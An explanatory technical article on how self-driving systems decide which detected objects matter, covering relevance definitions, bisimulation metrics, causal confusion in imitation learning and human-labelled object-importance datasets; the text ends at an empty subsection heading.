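# Which Objects Matter to a Driving Model: Position, Context and Control

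## Why the same kind of object can matter or not

A self-driving system has to find the objects around the vehicle and work out which of them should change how it drives. Most objects on an ordinary street should not change it. They include parked cars, traffic behind a barrier, people walking away from the kerb and faces on posters, and a vehicle that reacted to all of them would hardly move. Engineers call the vehicle the system drives the *ego vehicle*. An object's *relevance* is how much it matters to the ego vehicle's driving. A *detector* is a model that finds objects in camera images or other sensor data and gives each one a class, such as "car", and a position.

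An object's class alone is a poor guide to whether it matters. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and 150 m ahead there are four things that a detector might label "car".

| Object | Motion | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading car, in the ego lane | 25 m/s, same direction | 5 m/s | 30 s |
| Wrong-way car, in the ego lane | 30 m/s, towards the ego vehicle | 60 m/s | 2.5 s |
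| Car on the separate opposite carriageway | 30 m/s, towards the ego vehicle | 60 m/s | none, it passes by |
| Car printed on a roadside billboard | none | 30 m/s (the billboard) | none, there is no vehicle |

Time to collision is the time until two road users meet if both keep their present motion. For two vehicles on the same line, it is the gap between them divided by the closing speed.

*Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) uses a reaction time of 1.5 s and emergency braking at 7 m/s². With those values, the ego vehicle needs about 109 m to stop, 45 m before the brakes act and 64 m after. The leading car is not an emergency, because the ego vehicle has to lose only 5 m/s, which uses up about 9 m of the gap. If the leading car keeps its speed, the ego vehicle could do nothing for 28 s and still avoid a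 collision. Braking cannot prevent a collision with the wrong-way car. The ego vehicle would still be moving at about 22 m/s on impact, and even if the other driver braked just as hard after the same delay, the two would need 219 m between them and have only 150 m. One of them has to steer out of the lane. The car on the opposite carriageway and the printed car require no response, and braking for the printed one would only endanger whoever is behind.

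The label "car" leaves out four facts that distinguish these cases: whether the object is physically there, where it is relative to the ego vehicle's future path, which way it is heading, and how it relates to the traffic rules and the ego vehicle's route.

The printed car is not physically present. Some datasets record this distinction. Open Images, a public collection of labelled photographs, gives a depicted object its usual class label and adds an attribute, "IsDepiction". Its documentation, *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes), Object Segmentations, Visual Relationships*, reserves this attribute for a cartoon or drawing of the object, "not a real physical instance". A detector trained only on class labels lacks this information, and in *bAdvertisement* (2022) a standard one mistakes a person pictured in a bus advertisement for an actual person. A car made by the Chinese company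 Li Auto made the same kind of mistake with a billboard on a real road.

The wrong-way car and the car on the opposite carriageway have the same class, distance, speed and heading, and differ only in lateral position, by a few metres. A system that ignored this difference would compute a time to collision of 2.5 s for both. Position matters relative to the ego vehicle's path, because on a bend the car straight ahead may well be in another lane. Heading matters too. If the leading car were in the same place but driving towards the ego vehicle at the same 25 m/s, the time to collision would drop from 30 s to 2.7 s.

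The effect of rules and route is harder to see in this scene because a motorway fixes most of them in advance. If there were no barrier and the ego vehicle's route turned left across the oncoming lane (in a country that drives on the right), it would have to wait for the oncoming car it could previously ignore. A traffic light can remove the need to wait. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a test in which an automated vehicle had a green light for its left turn but still gave way to a car on the crossing road that faced a red one. Its prediction system ignored traffic lights and expected the other car to drive through the junction. Other cars can also matter when the ego vehicle has priority. In the same work, Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, had the right of way in a roundabout and responded to aggressive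 merging cars only once they were in its path, which led to several crashes.

*Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) includes a case similar to the billboard, in which a truck carries a traffic light as cargo. The light is solid and on the road ahead, but traffic rules don't require anyone to obey it. Context can also determine whether a vehicle should keep driving. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) contrasts a printed stop sign, where driving on can be right and braking is the anomaly, with a fire hose full of water across the lane, which resembles flat debris but means the vehicle should not simply continue.

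### From sensor data to a plan

Engineers build driving systems in two broad ways. A modular system passes information through a series of modules, which Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists as usually sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. The detector is part of perception. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. The *planner* chooses the ego vehicle's future path and speed, and control turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking. Each module gets most of its information about the scene from the previous one, and Kapse points out that a detector typically outputs a bounding box and a class label without the surrounding context.

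How much the box contains depends on the labels that a detector learns from. Waymo's *Perception* page, which documents the robotaxi company's public dataset, describes two kinds. A 3D box, drawn in laser scanner data, has a position, a size and a heading. A 2D box encloses the visible part of a vehicle in a camera image and has neither distance nor heading, so a detector that reproduced only 2D boxes could return much the same rectangle for all four cars. The dataset also has areas without labels, such as the opposite side of a highway, where one of the four cars is driving. The dataset's designers therefore judged what was relevant before anyone trained a model on it.

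A driving system can detect an object and then wrongly disregard it, a failure that a test of the detector alone would miss. In a simulated test in *DynNPC* (2024), the system detected a slow vehicle near its path but wrongly predicted priority and so tagged the vehicle "Ignored". When that vehicle turned, the system did not slow down and hit it from the side.

In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to engineers optimising each module separately, with detection scores that are only weakly related to planning. One remedy is to compute the relevance of each object and rank detectors by whether they find the relevant ones. Ceccarelli (2024) extends this approach to the planner's input in *Object criticality for safer navigation*.

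The alternative is an *end-to-end driving model*, a single trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path or controls. ALVINN, an early example from 1989, steered a vehicle using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarse laser range image. Such a network doesn't need a component that labels cars or determines whether they are real. Most current models have much more structure than ALVINN, including explicit representations of objects and lanes. Guan and colleagues call them end-to-end because training couples all these parts to the final driving behaviour. Some recent models, known as vision-language-action models, build on networks trained on images and text.

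End-to-end training removes the fixed hand-over between modules, so information can no longer be lost there. The network may still lose it elsewhere, and when the vehicle brakes for no visible reason, there may be no bounding box or tag to inspect.

PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives a list of objects instead of images, is an intermediate case. According to Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, its input consists of a map of the road layout seen from above, the speed limit, the route as 20 points one metre apart, and a box for each object with its relative position, heading and class. This input covers position, heading, the route and some of the rules, but it doesn't indicate whether a listed object is physically there. If a detector had listed the printed car, PlanT 2.0 would receive it as an ordinary vehicle.

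### Learning from recordings and testing against them

Most learned planners come from *imitation learning*, which trains a model to copy recorded expert driving. The expert may be a person or, for PlanT 2.0, a rule-based program with full knowledge of the simulated world. The recording shows what the expert did but usually not why. A driver who passes the billboard and the oncoming traffic at a steady 30 m/s responds correctly to both, but a model that ignored every vehicle more than 100 m away would fit that recording as well as one that had learned which vehicles matter. The two models would respond differently to the wrong-way car, but the data will hardly ever include one.

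This can lead to *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions in the data but does not cause them. Guan and colleagues warn that a jointly trained model may rely too much on the ego vehicle's own motion or the route signal and too little on the camera images. They also describe two other problems with copying an expert. The same view can require different actions depending on where the vehicle is going, so designers add a route command such as "turn left" to the input. And once the model strays from the expert's path, it encounters situations that are rare in the recordings, where small errors can accumulate and cause a collision.

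The faults that testers find depend on how they test the planner. *Open-loop testing* compares the model's plan with a recording, usually by *displacement error*, the average distance between the planned path and the recorded one. It needs few resources and is easy to repeat. But a plan that trails the recorded path by two metres gets the same error as one that runs two metres to the left of it, even if the second plan hits the barrier. Open-loop testing also never exposes the model to the consequences of its own mistakes. In *closed-loop testing*, the model drives, normally in a simulator, and its actions affect what its sensors receive next.

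Some tests mix features of open-loop and closed-loop testing. *DriveE2E* (2025) distinguishes the two protocols by what moves the other road users and where the ego vehicle's observations come from. In open-loop testing, both come from a recording. In typical closed-loop testing, algorithms move the other road users and a simulator generates the observations. The *DriveE2E* benchmark generates the observations but replays the other road users from real recordings, so they do not react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle braked for the printed car in such a test, the car behind would still follow its recorded path.

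### Four definitions of relevance

To judge whether a model responds to the right objects, researchers need to define which objects those are. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compare three of the competing definitions, and a fourth is geometric.

Under the definition closest to safety engineering, an object is relevant if failing to detect it could endanger safety. *Safe Perception* (2022) applies this definition by marking out a zone around the ego vehicle. The zone excludes objects that are far away or pulling away quickly, because they cannot collide with the ego vehicle in the near future. Within the zone, the system must detect at least the nearest object in every lane.

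Other researchers use human judgement or behaviour to decide which objects matter. An annotator may mark the objects that a driver ought to consider, or the researcher may look for whatever made a human driver stop or change lane. Waymo distributes labels of this sort, called Causal Agents, which mark the road users whose presence influences human drivers' behaviour. The two methods can select different objects, because drivers sometimes fail to react to things they should have seen.

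The geometric definition can be applied without an accident or a witness. Mori and colleagues define an object as relevant if, under worst-case assumptions about everything uncertain, it can change the set of viable trajectories, meaning the paths and speeds still open to the ego vehicle. The leading car therefore counts at 150 m, even though the time to collision is 30 s. In the worst case, it brakes at 10 m/s² while the ego vehicle accelerates at 10 m/s² throughout its reaction time and only then brakes at 7 m/s². The ego vehicle would need 201 m to stop, but the gap and the leading car's stopping distance total only 181 m. The car on the opposite carriageway also counts, because the method assumes no reliable knowledge of the lanes and projects the motion of both vehicles onto the line between them.

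Mori and colleagues deliberately accept such false alarms because they want to list everything a detector must not miss. On German motorways, that list includes objects up to 250 to 400 m away. A simple threshold on time to collision is also geometric but gives a different answer. The thresholds they cite from the literature range from 1.5 to 4 s, and all of them would exclude the leading car. A 4 s threshold would include the wrong-way car, but a 1.5 s threshold would miss it until it came within 90 m.

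Lusvarghi and Gozalvez count an object as relevant if removing it shifts the planned speed or path by more than the planner's background noise. To test this, they delete one object from the scene, hold the rest fixed and measure how the plan changes, a procedure known as *counterfactual removal*.

Removal measures what does matter to one particular model, rightly or wrongly, whereas the other three definitions use danger, human judgement and geometry as standards for what ought to matter. (A driver's reaction is a rough standard, because it records what mattered to that driver.) By the removal definition, the printed car is relevant to a planner that slows down for it, and the wrong-way car is irrelevant to a planner that holds its course towards it. Both results are faults in the planner, not in the measurement, but recognising them as faults requires an outside standard.

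The comparison has to cover more than one kind of scene, because a planner can agree with the standard for a bad reason. For example, a planner that slows for any vehicle ahead in its lane will respond correctly to a leading car at 25 m/s, but it will also slow unnecessarily for a car pulling away at 40 m/s.

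## Theory: what a model must retain about an object to drive well

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, gives an exact way to state what a driving model may forget. It treats driving as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's return is the sum of its future rewards, each discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Q*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards.

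A model that merges two states has to act the same way in both. Merging them does no harm if the same action a is best in both and has the same expected return, Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a). If the best action or its expected return differs, the model must keep the states apart. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) lists this rule among five ways of merging states and cites a proof that the best plan for the merged states is then also best for the original ones.

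The rule has to include the return because two situations can share a best action but differ in how well they turn out. Suppose the ego vehicle can take either of two motorway exits. One ends in a slow queue and the other in stationary traffic just beyond a crest. The best action on reaching either is to brake, but on the second exit the ego vehicle will probably hit something anyway. A model that kept only the best action would merge the two situations and have no basis for preferring the first exit. Walsh and colleagues construct a small grid world with the same problem. The coordinate X is enough to determine the agent's best action there, but an agent that plans with X alone ends up with a worse policy (its rule for choosing actions) than one that plans with both X and Y.

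A class label alone fails the test. A planner that receives only "car ahead" gets the same input in all four motorway scenes described earlier, so it has to respond to them in the same way. If it steers out of the lane to avoid the wrong-way car, it also does so when the car is only a picture on a poster, and if it holds its course, it hits the wrong-way car 2.5 s later.

The criterion also lets a model discard much of the information about objects. The car on the opposite carriageway and the car on the billboard both leave the ego vehicle free to continue at 30 m/s with the same expected return, so a model may merge those two scenes with each other and with an empty road. It may not merge them with the scene containing the leading car. Holding 30 m/s may be the best action for the moment there too, but the expected return is lower because the ego vehicle will have to slow down or change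 lane within half a minute.

McCallum built a learning algorithm on a close relative of this rule. In *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, his agent split an internal state only when doing so helped it predict its return. McCallum (1996), in *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, applied a later version, U-Tree, to a simulated four-lane highway. The agent steers but cannot control its speed. It loses 10 points when it scrapes past a slower truck, loses 1 when a fast truck behind it sounds its horn, and otherwise gains 0.1 per step. U-Tree starts with one internal state and splits a state when a statistical test finds that the two parts lead to different future rewards. The simulated world has over 21,000 states, but U-Tree needed only 143 and drove better than a policy that an expert had written by hand in two hours. However, the agent's sensors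 directly supplied facts that a model starting from camera images has to work out, such as whether the agent was looking at a truck and whether that truck was getting closer.

### Measuring how different two scenes are

Taken literally, the criterion merges almost nothing. If the gap to the leading car is one centimetre longer, the expected return changes slightly, and the two scenes count as different. Researchers therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance, the *bisimulation metric*. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a common version, which measures the distance between two states for an agent that follows a fixed policy:

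d(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ · W(P₁, P₂; d)

The first term is the difference between the immediate rewards in the two states. In the second term, P₁ and P₂ are the probability distributions over possible next states, and W is the Wasserstein distance between them. W is the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The definition is therefore recursive, because two scenes are close if they give the same reward now and lead to scenes that are themselves close. When the next state is certain, W is the distance between the two next states, and the expression expands into a sum of reward differences, each discounted by how far ahead it lies.

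Two motorway scenes that differ only in a roadside billboard have a distance of zero. The ego vehicle makes the same progress in both, so the reward difference is zero. At each later step, the scenes still differ only in the billboard until the ego vehicle has passed it, so every term in the sum is zero. The billboard's size and brightness have no effect because pixels do not appear in the formula.

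Suppose instead that two scenes differ only in the lateral position of an oncoming car, which is in the ego lane in the first and on the opposite carriageway in the second. The immediate rewards are again equal. If the policy holds its course, a collision follows after 2.5 s (50 steps of 0.05 s), but only in the first scene. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the distance between the scenes is at least 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, of the collision penalty, so a few metres of lateral position affect the distance more than any difference in paint.

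The discount factor has a large effect here. Any collision with the leading car would happen after 30 s, or 600 steps, and at the same discount factor only 0.24% of its penalty would count toward the distance. To make the model retain distant slow traffic, a designer has to choose a discount factor closer to 1 or use longer steps.

The original metric is stricter. It assumes no policy and takes the largest difference over all possible actions, including foolish ones. On a road without a central barrier, it would keep an oncoming car that is safely in its own lane, because steering into that car is a possible action. The fixed-policy version would largely drop that car if the policy always stays in lane. This saves capacity, but the car matters once a fallen load blocks the ego lane and the ego car might use the oncoming lane to get around it. *Bisimulation* is therefore more cautious than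 the control criterion. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) places it at the fine end of a hierarchy of ways to merge states, with grouping by best action alone at the coarse end.

### Training on rewards instead of pixels

*Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) uses the metric to train an encoder, the part of the network that compresses a camera image into a short list of numbers. Training adjusts the encoder until the distance between the lists for two images equals the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next lists. A second network learns to make those predictions, and soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learns to drive from the encoder's lists.

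A common alternative trains the encoder so that another network can rebuild the original image from the compressed version. The training error is then a sum over pixels, so objects that cover more of the image count for more. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object's width in the image is 1,000 times its real width divided by its distance. A billboard of 14.6 by 4.3 m at 50 m measures 292 by 86 pixels, or about 25,000 pixels. A car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high at 150 m measures 12 by 10 pixels, or 120. Leaving the car out adds as much squared error as getting every pixel of the billboard wrong by 7% of the car's contrast with the road. An encoder with limited capacity can therefore reduce the error more by sharpening the billboard than by including the wrong-way car. When that car is 50 m away and 0.8 s from impact, it still covers only 1,080 pixels.

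Reconstruction, however, needs no rewards, and an encoder that keeps everything can serve any later task. Zhang and colleagues found that a reconstruction-based method generally did best on simulated robots with plain backgrounds, and that their own method did better only when they put moving video behind the robot. They also point out that a representation learned for walking should transfer to running but not to picking up objects, because the encoder will have discarded the objects. By the same reasoning, a driving reward that never penalises running a red light does not train the encoder to keep traffic lights.

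Their driving test uses the CARLA simulator. The ego vehicle has 1,000 steps of 0.05 s to get as far as it can along a figure-of-eight highway with 20 other moving vehicles. Its five roof cameras together cover 300 degrees in an image of only 84 by 420 pixels. The table gives averages over 100 episodes after 100,000 training steps. The first column is soft actor-critic working directly from pixels. DeepMDP is an earlier method that also learns to predict rewards and next states.

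| Measure | Soft actor-critic | DeepMDP | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes (100 m) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
| Distance driven | 123.2 m | 106.7 m | 179.0 m |
| Crash intensity | 4,604 | 1,958 | 2,673 |
| Average steering | 16.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Average braking | 1.3% | 4.3% | 1.6% |

Zhang and colleagues report that their method's final performance was 46.8% higher than the next best method's, based on three training runs per method. Encoders trained by reconstruction did poorly. The new encoder helped the agent drive further, but the agent still failed in three-quarters of episodes, and DeepMDP had milder crashes. A plot of the learned representation supports the idea behind the method more directly. In the plot, scenes with an obstacle on the right lie close together whether the obstacle is a dark wall, a bright car or a truck, and the sun's position makes little difference.

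The experiment provides little evidence about the four-car scene because each camera spreads 60 degrees over 84 pixels, giving a focal length of about 73 pixels, and a car at 150 m would cover less than one pixel. The reward also determines which scenes count as the same. It adds the metres gained along the highway and subtracts a steering penalty and 0.0001 times the collision impulse in newton-seconds. If a 1,500 kg car hits a wall at 30 m/s, the impulse is 45,000 newton-seconds and the penalty is 4.5, equivalent to losing 4.5 m of progress. Most of the reward lost in a crash therefore comes from the driving that it cuts short. Two scenes that differed only in a glancing blow, after which the ego vehicle could carry on, would be nearly identical by this metric.

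Theory gives limited assurance about merging scenes that are close but not equal. Zhang and colleagues define a distance between states that weights the reward term by 1 − c and the future by c. They show that if a model merges states within a distance ε, the best achievable return changes by at most 2ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − c)). With γ and c both at 0.99, this limit is 20,000ε. Returns can vary by at most 100 times the range of the reward, so the guarantee is uninformative unless ε is below 0.5% of that range.

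Later work found that the distances the method learns can grow without limit or collapse to zero, according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Collapse is a particular risk when rewards are rare or nearly constant, because all states then look equivalent early in training. Ordinary motorway driving fits this description, since hours of steady progress without a collision contain almost no reward differences from which an encoder could learn that a wrong-way car is special. The survey describes a remedy by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, who limit the size of the representation, add an artificial reward, and train the encoder to help predict which action led from one state to the next.

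Other papers change the metric itself. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that existing methods learn better policies with a revised metric, and *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) weights the reward and transition terms separately. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), which concerns planning from images in general, drops the reward term, so that two states are close if they develop similarly under the same actions. This suits driving data, which usually come without rewards. But without a reward term, a distance of zero between all states satisfies the equation, so another part of the training has to keep them apart. Dropping the term also makes it harder to explain why the model should keep a small car and drop a large billboard, since both move through the view predictably.

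### How a model can learn the wrong cause

Imitation learning supplies only the expert's actions and no rewards, which makes the causal confusion described earlier possible. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models that learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A receives an image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

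A model can predict the expert's braking accurately from the light alone. Suppose a recording lasts 60 s at 20 frames per second, and the expert brakes once, for 3 s, when a pedestrian steps out. The light appears one frame after the braking begins and goes out one frame after it ends. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong in only 2 of 1,200 frames, which makes it 99.8% accurate, and it doesn't require the model to find a pedestrian. When a model that learned this rule drives, the light is off at first, so the model doesn't brake and the light stays off, even if a pedestrian steps out. If something did turn the light on, the model would never release the brake.

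In the recordings, the hazard makes the expert brake, and braking turns on the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard as a hidden common cause of both. The light is a reliable sign of danger only while the driver reacts to danger. Testing a model on held-out recordings cannot reveal that it relies on the light, because the expert is driving in those too.

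de Haan and colleagues demonstrated the effect in simple control tasks and video games by showing the model its previous action. In the game Pong, the model with this extra information predicted unseen expert actions better and played worse. For driving they reproduce results by Wang and colleagues from the video game GTA V, where one model received the ego vehicle's past path and another did not. The model with the history had the lower prediction error (0.834 against 0.989) but covered 145 units of distance against 269 and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. The spread was wide, at 5.7 and 2.6 collisions, and a history changes more than access to past actions, so the comparison fits causal confusion without proving it.

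Their remedy is to train one network to act with every possible subset of its input variables, then test the subsets. They either let the network act with different subsets and compare the rewards, or ask the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. This identified the true causes in two simple control tasks. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that these were simplified environments into which the researchers had inserted the misleading variable. Its own method handles only the case where the misleading variable is the previous action, but needs no trials in the environment.

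### What recordings cannot reveal

Better analysis of the recordings may not reveal the true causes. A standard method tests whether a variable still carries information about the expert's next action once the previous state and action are known. de Haan and colleagues tried it on a toy task in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Taken alone, the two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the misleading variable shared 0.654. Given the previous state and action, the figures fell to 0.013 and 0.019 for the causes and 0.027 for the misleading variable, so the method would have identified no causes of the expert's actions. The previous state and action fully determine the car's new state, so once they are known, the true causes add no information about the expert's next action.

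Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *CADET* that driving recordings alone can't show whether a planner depends on the right objects. Suppose that in every recording a mailbox stands beside the road exactly when a pedestrian is crossing. One planner has learned to stop for pedestrians and another to stop for mailboxes. Both reproduce every recorded action, so their errors are equal. Sorting the recordings by weather, time of day or city doesn't help, because the coincidence holds in each group. Deleting the pedestrian from the first planner's input and the mailbox from the second's would reveal what each planner depends on, but not which dependence is a fault.

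The argument holds strictly only when the correlation is perfect. Real streets have plenty of mailboxes without pedestrians, and each one is evidence against the second planner. Training may still leave a model relying on a correlation that holds in 99% of cases, because the exceptions add so little to the total error, but a researcher who suspects the correlation can look for those exceptions. The hard cases are correlations that nobody has thought of or that have no exceptions in the data.

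Guo and colleagues therefore bring in a standard from outside the recordings. They use it to audit finished planners, and it gives each detected object a physical plausibility:

ρ = c · max(π, τ) · ω

Here c is the detector's confidence, π measures how far the object or its predicted motion overlaps the corridor in which the ego vehicle can drive, and τ rises from 0 towards 1 as the time to collision shrinks. The weight ω depends on the object's class and can be higher for pedestrians, for instance. They call a planner's heavy dependence on an object spurious if the object's ρ is near zero. If the corridor reaches far enough ahead, the formula correctly gives high values to the two cars in the ego lane and values near zero to the other two.

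The formula does this without information about which objects are printed and which are solid. It uses the detector's boxes, so if the detector mistakenly placed the printed car in the ego lane, ρ would be high and braking for it would count as justified.

### Objects that matter for what they reveal

A more fundamental difficulty is that an object can matter without being able to hit anything. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a pedestrian crossing on a road with two lanes in its direction. A car in the other lane has stopped at the crossing and hides anyone walking in front of it. The stopped car is outside the ego vehicle's corridor and its time to collision is infinite, so π, τ and ρ are all zero. By the definition of Guo and colleagues, a planner that slows down because of this car has a spurious dependence.

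Under the control criterion, by contrast, the model must keep the stopped car, because the car changes the best action. If slowing down carries a penalty of 1 and hitting a pedestrian a penalty of 10,000, slowing is better whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. With the other lane empty and the crossing in full view, the chance might be 1 in 100,000, so the best action is to continue. With the stopped car blocking the view, it might be 1 in 5, and continuing has an expected penalty of 2,000, against 1 for slowing. These figures are illustrative, but with these two chances the best action differs between the scenes for any break-even point between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5.

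Neither the stopped car nor the brake light is dangerous, and both accompany a danger that lies elsewhere, but they differ in what maintains that association. The brake light depends on whoever drives the ego vehicle, so its link to the pedestrian breaks when the model takes over. The stopped car depends on another driver, who can see the pedestrian and will stop whether a person or a model is driving the ego vehicle. De Haan and colleagues capture this difference by defining a cause as whatever influences the expert's action, and an experiment can identify such causes. Switching on the dashboard light doesn't change how the expert drives, but putting a stopped car at the crossing makes a careful expert slow down.

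The bisimulation metric can also account for the stopped car through its transition term. When a car is stopped in the other lane, the states that follow may include a pedestrian in the ego lane, which is rare when the other lane is empty. The distance between the two scenes is therefore large, even though no collision with the stopped car is possible. This requires the agent's state to include what it can infer about things it cannot see. Zhang and colleagues do not address this problem explicitly and treat a few stacked images as the complete state. A learned metric also has to estimate its probabilities from data, and if a mailbox always appeared with a pedestrian in that data, it would seem just as informative as the stopped car.

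Each approach is weak where the other is strong. The physical standard cannot be misled by coincidences in the recordings because it ignores everything that only the recordings could teach, including how other drivers behave. Guo and colleagues give a building facade as an example of something a planner should not depend on. They are right about most buildings, but the front of a school is a fair reason to expect children.

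With sight lines added, the standard would also count any object that hides a place from which someone could reach the ego vehicle's path. The standard would still be geometric, and it would now include the stopped car. But it would also include every parked van on the street, since a parked van hides as much as a stopped one. To tell them apart, the standard would have to account for the fact that drivers stop at crossings for people. A designer can write this knowledge about behaviour as a rule or estimate it from data, though estimating it may reintroduce the coincidences.

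Sight lines suggest a useful test, however. If the ego vehicle has a clear view and nobody is in front of the stopped car, the car provides little further information, and a sound planner should respond to it much less. A planner that slowed equally whether the view was open or blocked would be reacting to the stationary car itself.

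## Human judgements of which objects matter

Drivers know that a car standing at a crossing may have stopped for someone, and that a car on a poster is only a picture. One way to collect this knowledge is to record where drivers look. Dr(eye)ve, a public dataset made with eye-tracking glasses, contains 555,000 frames of such recordings.

However, gaze is a poor substitute for a judgement of relevance. Gao, Tawari and Martin (2019), in *Goal-oriented Object Importance Estimation in On-road Driving Videos*, note that drivers look at billboards out of personal interest. Drivers also look at things one at a time, so their gaze at any moment misses much of what matters. Zhang, Tawari and colleagues (2020), in *Interaction Graphs for Object Importance Estimation in On-road Driving Videos*, give the example of a good driver who attends to everyone in a group crossing the road but looks at one small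 region. Labels based on gaze could mark a car printed on a billboard as relevant and omit a pedestrian the driver had noticed in peripheral vision. Several research groups have therefore asked people directly which objects matter.

### How the datasets are made

In *Are All Objects Equal?*, Ohn-Bar and Trivedi (2017) showed 18 people in a driving simulator videos from KITTI, a public collection of real drives. Each person watched a short video twice, imagined driving in a similar situation, and rated how much attention they would have given each object in every tenth frame, from 1 (high importance) to 3 (low). Gao and colleagues' annotators also imagined themselves driving, but they knew whether the ego vehicle was about to turn. They drew a box around every road user that was relevant to the vehicle's control decision.

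In *Rank2Tell*, Sachdeva, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) gave annotators roughly the information a driver would have: the joined images from three cameras, the ego vehicle's speed and an arrow showing its intended direction. The annotators could look back over the last four seconds of video but not ahead, so hindsight couldn't affect their labels. They rated each important object and wrote down why it mattered.

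The HOIST dataset uses simulated traffic seen from above. Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023), in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*, hired 188 people with US driving licences and showed them 13-second videos. In the last frame, the annotators marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they took control at that moment. The overhead view gives more context than a front camera, but it can also show a vehicle that a truck would hide from a camera-based model.

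Two other groups added labels to existing recordings. *Important Object Identification with Semi-Supervised Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Gang and colleagues, 2022) included traffic lights and stop signs, and its annotators generally counted nearby parked cars as important because they might pull out. For *On-Road Object Importance Estimation* (Nan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), experienced drivers labelled more of KITTI, creating the TOI dataset.

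| Source | Recordings | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohn-Bar and Trivedi | KITTI | about 17,000 objects | high, moderate, low |
| Gao and colleagues | 743 drives through Californian intersections | over 8,000 frames, 4,268 important objects | important or not |
| Li and colleagues | Honda's H3D | 7,517 labelled cases, 4,241 unlabelled | important or not |
| Gupta and colleagues (HOIST) | simulated traffic | 409 videos, 642 important objects | important or not |
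| Sachdeva and colleagues (Rank2Tell) | intersections | 116 clips of about 20 s | high, medium, low, not important |
| Nan and colleagues (TOI) | KITTI, 28 scenes | 44,120 objects, 5,052 of them important | important or not |

The wording of the question probably affects the answers a good deal. In Gao and colleagues' data, 56.6% of frames contain no important object, even after they removed the frames in which a red light made all other road users irrelevant. In HOIST, only 8.8% of videos contain none. Part of the difference comes from the choice of scenes, since Gupta and colleagues limited the number of videos with plain straight-lane driving. But HOIST also deliberately includes cars that a careful driver would watch even though they may not influence the ego vehicle's present control decision, such as a car that keeps its place in the next lane. Gao's labels, like the human causal labels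 that Waymo distributes, cover only objects that influence driving.

Annotators agree well on which objects to ignore and less well on the rest. Li and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.934, and Sachdeva and colleagues report 0.92. This is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between objects rather than between annotators. In Sachdeva and colleagues' data, all five annotators agreed on 86% of the objects most often rated "not important", but on only 28% of those most often rated high, 6% of those most often rated medium and under 1% of those most often rated low. In one scene, the ego vehicle is turning right towards a pedestrian on the crosswalk. Four annotators rated the pedestrian as important, and the fifth wrote that the pedestrian was of no importance.

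How such disputes are settled affects the finished labels. If two of five annotators mark an object, Rank2Tell counts it as important, whereas HOIST leaves it out of the evaluation. HOIST requires three votes for an important object, but 188 people labelled 15 videos each, which is about seven people per video, so three votes can be a minority. Nan and colleagues had a second driver check the first one's labels and brought in a third if those two could not agree. This gives every object a definite label but hides which labels were disputed.

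An object's class helps predict its importance in Ohn-Bar and Trivedi's data. By the median vote, 48% of the labelled cyclists have high importance, compared with 10% of pedestrians and 2% of vehicles, many of which are parked. But Nan and colleagues count only eight scenes in this dataset, and the same cyclist can appear in many frames, so a few individuals could account for much of the difference.

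Position also helps predict the ratings, but only partly. The highly important objects were unobstructed and within about 40 m, but objects that close received every level of rating. The annotators gave reasons such as a barrier between the lanes or the direction of a pedestrian's head. With the reaction time and braking assumed for the motorway scene, the ego vehicle can stop within 35 m from 50 km/h, but at 30 m/s it covers 40 m in 1.3 s. A network trained on these labels would have few if any examples of highly important objects at 150 m, so there is little reason to trust its rating of the wrong-way car at that distance.

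### Making a detector's mistakes count differently

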